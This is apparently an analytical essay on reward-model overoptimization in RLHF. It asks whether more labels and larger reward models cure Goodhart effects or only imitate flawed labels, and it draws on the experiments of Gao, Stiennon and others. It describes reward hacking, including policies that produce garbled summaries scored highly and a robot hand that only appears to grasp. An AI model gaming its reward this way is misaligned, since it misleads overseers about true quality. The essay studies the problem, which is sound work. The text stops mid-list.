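# Do more data and larger reward models remove Goodhart effects as they remove overfitting?

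## Reward models, Goodhart's law and overfitting

A reward model is a neural network that predicts, as a single number, how much people will like an AI system's output. Developers use one because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, and because one training run can produce a million outputs, which would cost too much to have people rate. The reward model is therefore a proxy, a measure that developers optimize in place of the goal itself.

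When a system optimizes a proxy hard enough, the proxy score tends to keep rising while performance on the actual goal stalls or gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law. One view is that overoptimization is ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in a small data set, and that more feedback and larger reward models will fix it. The opposing view is that part of the error lies in what the feedback rewards, so more data and larger models reproduce that error more accurately.

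### From comparisons to a score

The standard way to build and use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a language model trained to predict text and then fine-tuned on examples of good answers. This model, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. RLHF aims to shift those probabilities towards outputs that people prefer.

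The first step is to collect comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public data set. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The labeler prefers the second answer, but the label does not record the reason. The second answer is more accurate, longer and more cautious, and a network fitted to this one label could learn to reward any of these qualities.

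Next, developers fit the reward model. They take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the network until its scores account for the labels. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If output A has score a and output B has score b, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

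With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained an early RLHF system at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they set zero at the average score of the summaries the posters had written.

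The Bradley-Terry formula rests on the assumption that labelers' mistakes favor no particular kind of output. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a model of a labeler who perceives each output's true reward plus a random error and picks the output with the larger sum. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and all have the same bell-like distribution (a standard Gumbel distribution).

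Fitting means making the recorded labels as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. In the example with scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. If a hundred labelers judge this pair and 73 choose A, the total penalty is smallest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1, where the formula gives a probability of 0.73. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the scores therefore reproduce the share of labelers who prefer each output, whatever their reasons.

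### Optimizing against the score

The last step is to use the scores to get better outputs. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n outputs from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires no further training. Reinforcement learning instead gradually changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence). This is the average, over the outputs that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a distance of zero. A policy that keeps only the better half of its former outputs, each now twice as likely, has moved log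 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only the best thousandth corresponds to 6.9 nats.

For best-of-n there is a convenient formula:

KL distance = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10 this gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats, so a hundred times as many draws adds only 4.5 nats. Researchers long treated the formula as exact, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the distance for this policy never exceeds 0.69 nats. The formula is close to correct for long texts, where the same output rarely appears twice among the n draws.

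In reinforcement learning, the developer usually sets the distance indirectly, by maximizing the average score minus β times the KL distance. The ideal solution, which actual training only approximates, multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Small errors in the score can therefore have large effects. With β = 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues chose for their main runs, the ideal solution makes a summary that the reward model overrates by 0.1 about seven times as likely as it should be, and one overrated by a full point hundreds of millions of times as likely.

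Distances are hard to compare between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning moves the policy further for the same improvement. The main reinforcement learning policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, whereas best-of-512 moves only 5.2. Yet at the same average score, labelers found the outputs of the two methods about equally good.

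### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it as a means of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the case in which optimization itself destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish four variants:

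- **Regressional:** choosing the outputs with the highest scores also chooses those whose scores contain the luckiest errors, so their true quality falls short of the score.
- **Extremal:** optimization pushes into unusual territory, where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer resembles the one people observed.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering the records.
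- **Adversarial:** another agent with goals of its own exploits the proxy, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is often mild, though. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, an output that scores 2 points above average has a true quality 1 point above average, on average. The score overstates the gain, but selecting harder for high scores still improves true quality.

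A score on the true goal that peaks and then falls needs further explanation, and the extremal variant of Goodhart's law is one candidate. Manheim and Garrabrant give two ways it can arise. The proxy may rest on too few observations or too simple a model, so that it is roughly right in familiar cases and wrong outside them. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may be different in new cases, so even a perfect model of the familiar ones misleads. More data and larger models bear directly on the first problem. To help with the second, the data would have to come from the new cases.

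The rise and fall is common enough in RLHF that Lambert draws it as a standard sketch in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject. As the amount of training or the KL distance increases, the proxy score keeps rising, while real quality rises at first, flattens out, and then declines.

Stiennon and colleagues recorded an early example with human judges. The experiment is now dated, since their summarizers had at most 6.7 billion parameters and the reward model in this test had 1.3 billion and was trained on roughly 47,000 comparisons. They trained a series of policies against that reward model, loosening the KL penalty to optimize harder, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by the posts' authors. Light optimization produced better summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually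 the higher the predicted preference, the less the labelers liked the summaries.

By a distance of 250 nats, optimization had led the policy to write every summary in one bizarre style that scored well. When a Reddit user wrote that the fridge had been broken for a month and the landlord had not repaired it, the policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of other posts, about a password left saved on a work computer or an unpursued interest in gymnastics, had nearly the same wording, with the same misspellings and run of question marks, and often ended with the same plea for help. Each summary still roughly conveyed the gist of its post.

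The distances help explain how this could happen. The most heavily optimized summaries in the reward model's training comparisons came from a policy only about 3 nats from its starting point. Reaching 250 nats by best-of-n would take around 10^109 draws per post. Labelers had never judged anything like the text the policy ended up producing, so the reward model's scores for it were extrapolation. Stiennon and colleagues pointed to the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons, and their caption to the curve describes the outcome as overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) later measured such curves systematically, with a fixed reward model in place of the human judges.

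### Overfitting

A model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it captures chance features of the data along with the pattern. Overfitting shows up as a small error on the training data and a large error on fresh data of the same kind, called the test error.

A standard illustration of overfitting uses one full period of a sine curve, which ranges from −1 to 1. Someone measures its height at ten points, with errors of about 0.3, and tries to recover the curve by fitting a polynomial to the readings. A polynomial of degree nine has ten adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all ten readings exactly, with zero training error. But it swings wildly between the readings, with some coefficients around a million, and predicts new readings badly. A polynomial of degree three misses most of the ten readings slightly but comes much closer to the sine curve.

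More data cures overfitting because independent errors largely cancel out. When the degree-nine polynomial is fitted to a hundred readings, its ten coefficients can't match a hundred separate errors. Some readings are too high and their neighbors too low, so the fitted curve ends up near the wave. The error of a simple average shrinks for the same reason, with the square root of the number of readings. If one reading is off by about 0.3, the mean of a hundred is off by about 0.03.

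More readings bring the fitted curve closer to the true wave only if the instrument's errors average out to zero. Suppose the instrument also drifts, so that it is correct at the left end of the wave and 0.5 too high at the right end, with the error growing steadily in between. Every new reading has the same drift. With a million readings, the polynomial closely matches the wave plus the drift. Tested against fresh readings from the same instrument, it shows an error of 0.3, which is just the scatter, so the fit looks as good as possible. But it is still wrong by 0.5 at the right end. Neither ten million readings nor a more flexible curve would fix this, because the drift is part of the pattern in the data. Detecting the error would require readings from an instrument without the same drift.

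Reward models are usually tested on comparisons held back from training, made by the same kind of labelers under the same instructions. Agreement with these comparisons shows that the reward model predicts the labelers' judgments on similar outputs, but not that the labelers are right. Lambert separates overfitting from overoptimization on similar grounds. In overfitting, the training and test scores measure the same task on different data, while in overoptimization the policy really improves on a metric that "was never quite right."

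The garbled summaries don't fit neatly into either category. The metric was wrong, but its error was in predicting the preferences of the labelers, who disliked those summaries as soon as they saw them. Their labels on such text would have provided the information needed to correct the metric.

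## The argument that overoptimization is a form of overfitting

More labels, on text of the right kind, would have cured the garbled Reddit summaries. The overfitting view extends this diagnosis to overoptimization in general. It rests on four premises:

1. The errors that optimization exploits are estimation errors, which come from having too few labels, and approximation errors, which come from a reward model too small or too rigid to represent the pattern in the labels.
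2. Both kinds of error shrink as developers add data and enlarge the model.
3. They shrink fast enough, on the outputs where the optimizer searches, to keep pace with the optimization.
4. The scores that the labels converge to, given unlimited data and capacity, reflect what people want.

The second premise is the least controversial, at least for average error on familiar outputs. The third is a stronger claim, because optimization concentrates on unusual outputs, where labels are scarce. The fourth concerns the labelers and their instructions rather than the learning. If it is false, the first premise is doubtful too, since a perfect reward model would then reproduce an error in the labels, and optimization would avoid exploiting that error only by luck.

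The claim that overoptimization dissolves can be weaker or stronger. On a modest reading, true quality still rises and falls, but it peaks later, so developers can optimize further before they have to stop. Another reading is that the gap narrows, so the proxy score overstates true quality by less at a given KL distance. The strongest reading is that true quality never falls, however hard anyone optimizes. A reward model could meet one of these standards and fail another, for example if its scores are nearly exact up to 20 nats and worthless at 100. A later peak is enough for a developer who regularly asks people to judge the policy's outputs and can stop when the judgments get worse, but not when nobody can check true quality, because then nobody knows where the peak is.

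### Where the errors enter

The first premise borrows its terms from statistics. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, set out the standard division, which compares a trained model with a perfect one. Approximation error is what the best possible network of a given size loses against a model that can represent anything. Estimation error is the further loss from having to choose that network on the basis of finite data. Optimization error is the loss from training that stops before it finds the best fit. Together they make up the whole shortfall:

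excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

A "perfect" reward model here is one that predicts labels perfectly. Larger networks reduce the first term, more labels reduce the second, and longer or better training reduces the third. Maier and colleagues argue that misspecification would remain even if all three were zero, because the model would satisfy an objective that still differed from its developers' goal.

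The labels are therefore a proxy for what people want, and the reward model is a proxy for the labels. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) similarly treats RLHF as a series of approximations, each of which can take the outcome further from what the developers wanted. Estimation and approximation error arise between the labels and the reward model, and misspecification arises between the goal and the labels.

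In the garbled summaries, the reward model failed to predict the labels. Labels can also fail to match the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. People watching the hand approved, so a perfect predictor of their approval would have given the fake grasp a high score. One way to tell the two failures apart is to show the optimized output to the labelers under the usual conditions. If they reject it, the reward model has mispredicted them. If they approve and the output still fails at the real task, the labels don't match the goal.

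Published accounts often blur the line between errors that more data would correct and errors that it would not. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers methods that skip the separate reward model, names two prevailing explanations of overoptimization: reward models have to score unfamiliar outputs, and they pick up spurious correlations. But a spurious correlation can be either kind of error. If a reward model favors long answers because the training set happened to contain few good short ones, more labels would fix the problem. They would only reinforce it if labelers prefer long answers regardless of content. In one passage, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) attributes the reward model's imperfection to finite data but then represents it as a feature favored in the preference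 data, which would also be favored in further data of the same kind.

### Why overfitting looks like the right diagnosis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that overfitting is the form Goodhart's law takes in machine learning. The training data are a proxy for the new cases a program will have to handle, and after long enough training, performance on new cases often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure effectively enough makes the thing it was meant to measure worse. One of his examples from outside computing is a school that teaches to a standardized test at the expense of broader skills.

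If Goodhart effects and overfitting share a structure, remedies for overfitting may also work against Goodhart effects outside machine learning. Machine learning engineers penalize complicated models, add random noise during training, and stop training when performance on held-out data starts to decline. Sohl-Dickstein suggests equivalents such as a small charge for each email, unannounced quizzes, and a short interval between a call for proposals and the deadline.

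A much larger model can also remove overfitting, even without new data. In a toy experiment, Sohl-Dickstein fitted models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to the same ten points. The two smaller models behaved much like the polynomials of degree three and nine, but the one with 10,000 parameters passed through every point and still varied smoothly between them. This result supports the second premise.

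The experiment doesn't bear on the fourth premise, because its proxy's only fault is that it consists of ten points. A school test has a different kind of fault, which is that it leaves out some skills. Testing a million more pupils would make the average score more precise, but the test would still leave out those skills. The first remedy on Sohl-Dickstein's list is to bring the proxy closer to the goal, and he thinks it would be a terrible idea to fix institutions by making them better at pursuing the wrong goals.

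Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the real objective includes performance on new samples. The overfitting view requires the reverse, that reward model overoptimization is always overfitting. That doesn't follow, because Goodhart's law can cover cases other than overfitting, and reward model overoptimization could be one of them.

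*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) mathematically derives overoptimization as a direct consequence of reward models overfitting a limited number of comparisons. For example, suppose two outputs are equally good and a labeler, forced to choose, picks one at random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty for this single comparison keeps shrinking as the chosen output's score rises relative to the other's, so the best fit makes the gap infinite. A policy that maximizes the score without constraint will then always produce the output the labeler happened to pick. With a thousand labels on the same pair, each output wins about half the comparisons, and the fitted gap is close to zero.

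More data does remove the problem here, but the derivation assumes the fourth premise, that the labels come from the true reward plus random mistakes. It also doesn't establish how many labels a given amount of optimization needs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simple model that the achievable gain grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow.

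*The Sweet Lesson*, a post, argues that solutions to AI safety should improve as computing power grows. In a forum discussion of the post, a commenter offered RLHF as an example. The commenter noted that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score and the gold reward diverge less when the reward model is larger, which suggests that larger reward models with more data are harder to exploit.

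According to the post, the ideal limit of the method must also be safe. Theory should study that limit, and experiments should check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice. The limit of reward modeling is a perfect predictor of labels, and whether that is safe depends on the labels. The experiments of Gao and colleagues can't show whether it is safe, because the gold reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results, which made the fourth premise true by construction. Gao, posting on a forum as leogao, acknowledged that the setup leaves out any mismatch between labels and human intent, and that this mismatch plausibly contains most of the difficulty of choosing an objective that matches what people want.

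### Bad measurement and bad generalization

In *Lecture 9*, a set of slides from a course on RLHF, Lambert argues against the overfitting view, writing that overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem." The policy's scores rise on held-out data as well as on the training data, so the usual check for overfitting does not detect the problem.

That is a fair description of the policy, but RLHF also trains a reward model, which can overfit even when the policy doesn't. One of Lambert's examples is the long, confident answer that scores well without being more helpful. People often prefer such answers, so the reward model may be predicting its labelers correctly. Another is a policy that repeats rare words, which no labeler asked for, because an accident of the reward model's training gave them a high score. Here the policy is exploiting a measurement error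 that comes from the reward model's failure to generalize. Lambert lists overfitting by the reward model among the possible causes of overoptimization, and calls it an open question which errors produce which failures.

The distinction also doesn't rule out optimism about scale. In *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a 2023 Interconnects post reporting on Schulman's talk, Lambert drew an early version of the distinction and expected bigger models to be the most likely solution.

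A 2022 Anthropic experiment, which Lambert uses as an illustration, shows that even a large reward model can fail to generalize. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one model and scored the policy's outputs with both. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score stopped producing gains in the second's. The two models had the same size and their training data came from the same pool of labels, so their disagreement must come mainly from which comparisons each was trained on. This is estimation error, and more data should reduce it. But the test can't detect an error that both halves of the data share. If labelers overrate flattery, both models will learn to overrate it, and their scores will rise together.

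Liu and colleagues raise a difficulty that applies even if the labels are sound. They treat reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without matching true value, as a problem of making decisions with a wrong model. The result depends on the model's error on the output that optimization selects, which can be large even when the average error is small. Optimization also changes which outputs appear, so accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence of accuracy on the new policy's outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's outputs.

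Liu and colleagues call all of this misspecification, but their argument covers errors from any source, including a shortage of labels. It therefore bears mainly on the third premise. A defender of the overfitting view can accept the argument and reply that developers should collect labels on the optimized policy's outputs.

That reply doesn't make the fourth premise sound, and neither do the remedies that Sohl-Dickstein borrows from machine learning. In the forum discussion with Gao, a commenter proposed regularization, the practice of favoring simpler models, as a general solution to Goodhart's law. Gao answered that it probably helps a lot but fails if the data are faulty or if the simplest pattern that fits them is a bad one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has argued that human raters err in regular, predictable ways, and such errors would make the simplest pattern a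 bad one.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much more data can help when it shrinks only one part of the reward model's error. Suppose the true values of a policy's outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score for each output is the output's true value plus two errors. The first is estimation error, with variance 1,000/M, where M is the number of labels. The second comes from a fixed bias in the labels, such as a preference for confident phrasing, which overrates some outputs and underrates others. Its variance is 0.25 however many labels there are. Both errors follow bell curves and are independent of the true value and of each other.

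A developer draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With 1,000 labels, the variance of the scores is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The winner's score is therefore about 3.24 × 1.5 = 4.86. To find how much of this is real, the developer can use a formula that Gao and colleagues prove for independent bell curves:

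true gain = proxy gain × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error).

Here the fraction is 1/2.25, or 44%, and the true gain is 2.16. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of labels. The last column shows what the developer would gain if the labels had no bias.

| Labels | Proxy gain | True gain | Gap | True gain without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.86 | 2.16 | 2.70 | 2.29 |
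| 10,000 | 3.77 | 2.79 | 0.98 | 3.09 |
| 100,000 | 3.64 | 2.89 | 0.75 | 3.23 |
| Unlimited | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 3.24 |

The first tenfold increase in labels adds 0.63 to the true gain and removes almost two-thirds of the gap. The second adds 0.10. After that, more labels add almost nothing, although the winning output still falls 0.72 short of its score. Removing the bias at that point would add 0.34, far more than any number of additional labels could. At 1,000 labels, removing it would add only 0.13, so a developer with little data is right to collect more before trying to remove the bias.

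More data makes the selected output more biased. The winner's score includes an average of 0.54 points of bias with 1,000 labels and 0.72 with unlimited labels. More labels reduce the random error in the score, so the optimizer selects more strongly for both bias and true value. More data is still better overall, because the true gain rises by more than the bias does.

In this model, the true gain never declines. With 1,000 labels, it is 1.03 for best-of-10, 1.67 for best-of-100 and 2.16 for best-of-1,000, and it keeps rising as the developer draws more samples. In the boldest sense of "dissolve", the model therefore has no problem to dissolve, even with few labels and a permanent bias. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when errors follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues did see the gold reward fall, and they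 conclude that something outside this model must be the cause. They expect it to be mostly the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimization reaches a range where the scores no longer track quality. Errors with heavy tails, where extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, can also cause a fall, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows with an example.

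True quality collapses in a version of the calculation where the reward model scores ordinary outputs perfectly, but one output in 1,000 is strange. A strange output has a true value of −2, and its score is −2 plus an error with a standard deviation of 4. Best-of-10 rarely includes a strange output, and the true gain is about 1.5. With best-of-1,000, a strange output is selected about one time in eleven, and the average true gain is still 2.8. Best-of-100,000 includes about 100 strange outputs. The one with the largest positive error is nearly always selected, and the true gain drops to about −2.

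Across all outputs, the variance of the error in this second case is only 0.016, a small fraction of the bias in the first, but all of the error is in the outputs that a strong search selects. Whether more labels would prevent the collapse depends on why the reward model overrates some strange outputs. If labelers have never seen such outputs, labeling them would lower their scores. If labelers also overrate them, new labels would confirm the scores, and the curve of true quality against optimization would not change.

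## Experiments with larger reward models and more data

Researchers can measure how much a reward model overrates the outputs that optimization selects if they have another score to treat as the truth. Gao and colleagues obtained one by replacing the human labelers with a large reward model. Most later experiments on reward model size and data copy their design.

### A reward model in place of people

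The stand-in for human judges was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. Gao and colleagues defined an answer's quality as this model's score, the gold reward. They had a policy write pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions and always labeled the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one. They used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for training and 10,000 for testing.

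Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. At each stage they scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. They scaled the gold reward so that the starting policy's outputs average 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the gold scores.

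The labels in this design are correct by construction, so the fourth premise of the overfitting view holds, and therefore so does the first, that the exploited errors are estimation and approximation errors. The design tests the other two premises, that these errors shrink with scale and that they shrink fast enough where the optimizer searches.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL distance. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had noticed that reward grows roughly in proportion to d during training. Their explanation was that, for small changes to a policy, reward grows in proportion to the size of the change, while KL distance grows with the square of that size.

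The gold reward R starts out rising with d but then bends down. Two formulas fit the curves well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). (The caption to the paper's plot of predicted peak scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's position rather than its height.) The gain falls back to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is βe^(α/β − 1). The gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak.

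The table shows what happens when β halves. The values are invented for illustration, with α fixed at 1.

| Method | β | KL distance at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4 nats | 1.0 |
| Best-of-n | 0.125 | 16 nats | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 7.4 nats | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 403 nats | 5.0 |

For best-of-n, halving β doubles the height of the peak and quadruples its KL distance. In this example, the best number of draws rises from about 150 to about 24 million, so few developers would reach the second peak. For reinforcement learning, the effect depends on the ratio of α to β and can be very large. The 403 nats in the last row is a reason to doubt the formula, because the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues had already turned to garble at 250 nats.

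Within a narrower range, the best-of-n formula predicted new results well. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and only then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Although that is sixty times as many draws, it raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

### Larger reward models

With the data and the policy held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, dropping by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy, so proxy size changed only β. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law and interpret its decline as a steady gain in robustness.

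A larger reward model gave a later and higher peak in true quality, which is good evidence that scale reduces overoptimization. Whether true quality would eventually stop falling altogether with enough scale depends on how far this trend continues.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that β is 0.20 for a proxy of 3 million parameters and drops by 0.05 with every tenfold increase. It would be 0.05 at 3 billion parameters and zero at 30 billion, where the gold reward would never decline. At 300 billion it would be −0.05, and the gold reward would rise ever faster as optimization continued. That can't happen if gold rewards follow a bell curve. For that case, Aouad and colleagues prove in their simplified model that no method can gain more than about 1.4 × d standard deviations. With α = 1 and β = −0.05, the formula exceeds this limit at around 70 nats, so the logarithmic trend can't continue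 indefinitely.

The decline in β might slow before β reaches zero. If β fell from 0.20 to 0.05 by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size, rather than by a constant amount, the two curves would never be more than about 0.025 apart over the range of sizes that Gao and colleagues tested. Yet with a constant factor, β would still be 0.02 at 300 billion parameters, and best-of-n would still peak, at around 635 nats. Three tenfold steps in size are too few to show whether the problem eventually disappears or only keeps shrinking. No established theory settles the question either. In a forum summary of the work, leogao wrote only that the team suspected deeper theoretical reasons behind the formulas.

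The gold model has 6 billion parameters, so a proxy of the same size and architecture could in principle reproduce it exactly, with no approximation error. A trend towards zero in this experiment may therefore partly reflect proxies approaching the gold model's size. Nobody knows what size of network, if any, could reproduce human judgment exactly.

### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train a 12-million-parameter proxy, and for best-of-n they tried every combination of model size and data size. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and a smaller gap between proxy and gold. But α and β changed less regularly with data than with model size, and the paper gives no formula for how they change with data. Aouad and colleagues later proposed their square-root-logarithmic formula for the height of the peak.

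Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, although Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other internal OpenAI results and may be an artifact of their setup.

To check whether the small reward models had trained for too short a time, Gao and colleagues trained them with one pass through 2,000 comparisons, four passes through the same 2,000, or one pass through 8,000 different ones. A reward model that guesses has an average penalty of 0.693 per test comparison. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 to 0.655. Repetition did not improve the gold reward after optimization, but new data improved it substantially.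 The reward models therefore lacked information about the gold model's preferences, as the overfitting view would predict.

They also tested the hypothesis that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and the amount of training data. If so, developers could judge a reward model's robustness from held-out comparisons without optimizing against it. They described the evidence for this from best-of-1,000 sampling as weak.

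Policy size seemed to matter much less than reward model size. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL distance for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. One might have expected the more capable policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner.

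### When the gold model is wrong

One of the paper's examples, a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, shows what it means to treat the gold model as the truth. From ten sampled answers, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked the standard one, a sponge, which has a gold reward of 0.48, but from a hundred it picked a confused sentence about tornadoes, which has a gold reward of −0.34. This drop in gold reward is overoptimization as the study defines it, and a better proxy would have avoided it.

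With 30,000 draws, the proxy picked an answer that describes a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity." Its gold reward is 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so choosing it counts as an improvement in this experiment, even though most people would say the sponge is the better answer. A larger proxy trained on more of the gold model's labels would pick the pothole more reliably.

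The pothole answer is a single case and proves little about averages, especially since Gao and colleagues report that scores on individual questions are erratic. But it shows a mismatch between labels and human intent. They name the absence of such mismatches from their experiments as the main limitation. The smooth decline in β therefore describes how well proxies learn to imitate a gold model, and it applies to people only to the extent that the fourth premise holds.

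### Newer experiments

Several groups have since repeated the experiment with open models. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used proxies of 70 million and 160 million parameters with a gold model of 7 billion, over repeated rounds of training.

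In 2026, Aouad and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward they could reach with up to 8,192 draws kept rising as they added comparisons. They then repeated the experiment with noisy labels, drawn at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, and about a third of these differed from the noiseless labels. The gold reward still grew in much the same way, as one would expect of errors that average out.

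*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of reward model size. Its reward models are judges, language models that read two outputs and write which is better. For a creative writing task, Raychev and colleagues trained a gold judge of 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They then used the gold judge's verdicts to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Policies wrote new pairs of stories, and training moved them towards the story in each pair that a smaller judge preferred.

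Policies trained with larger judges did better, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak gold rating was 1,488 with a judge of 4 billion parameters, 1,549 with one of 8 billion and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and on the usual scale a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The pattern was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, as the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

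The reasoning judges also produced the study's hardest result to reconcile with the overfitting view. At every size, they agreed with the gold judge on held-out stories more often than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the direct judge reached a higher peak, by 126 Elo points on average across all eight. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points against 60. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. But a similar reversal appeared within a single reasoning judge's training run, where a version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

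So a reward model can become more accurate on familiar outputs and less useful as a target. Other work points the same way:

- *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives the same warning as Liu and colleagues about measuring accuracy on outputs unlike those the policy produces during training.
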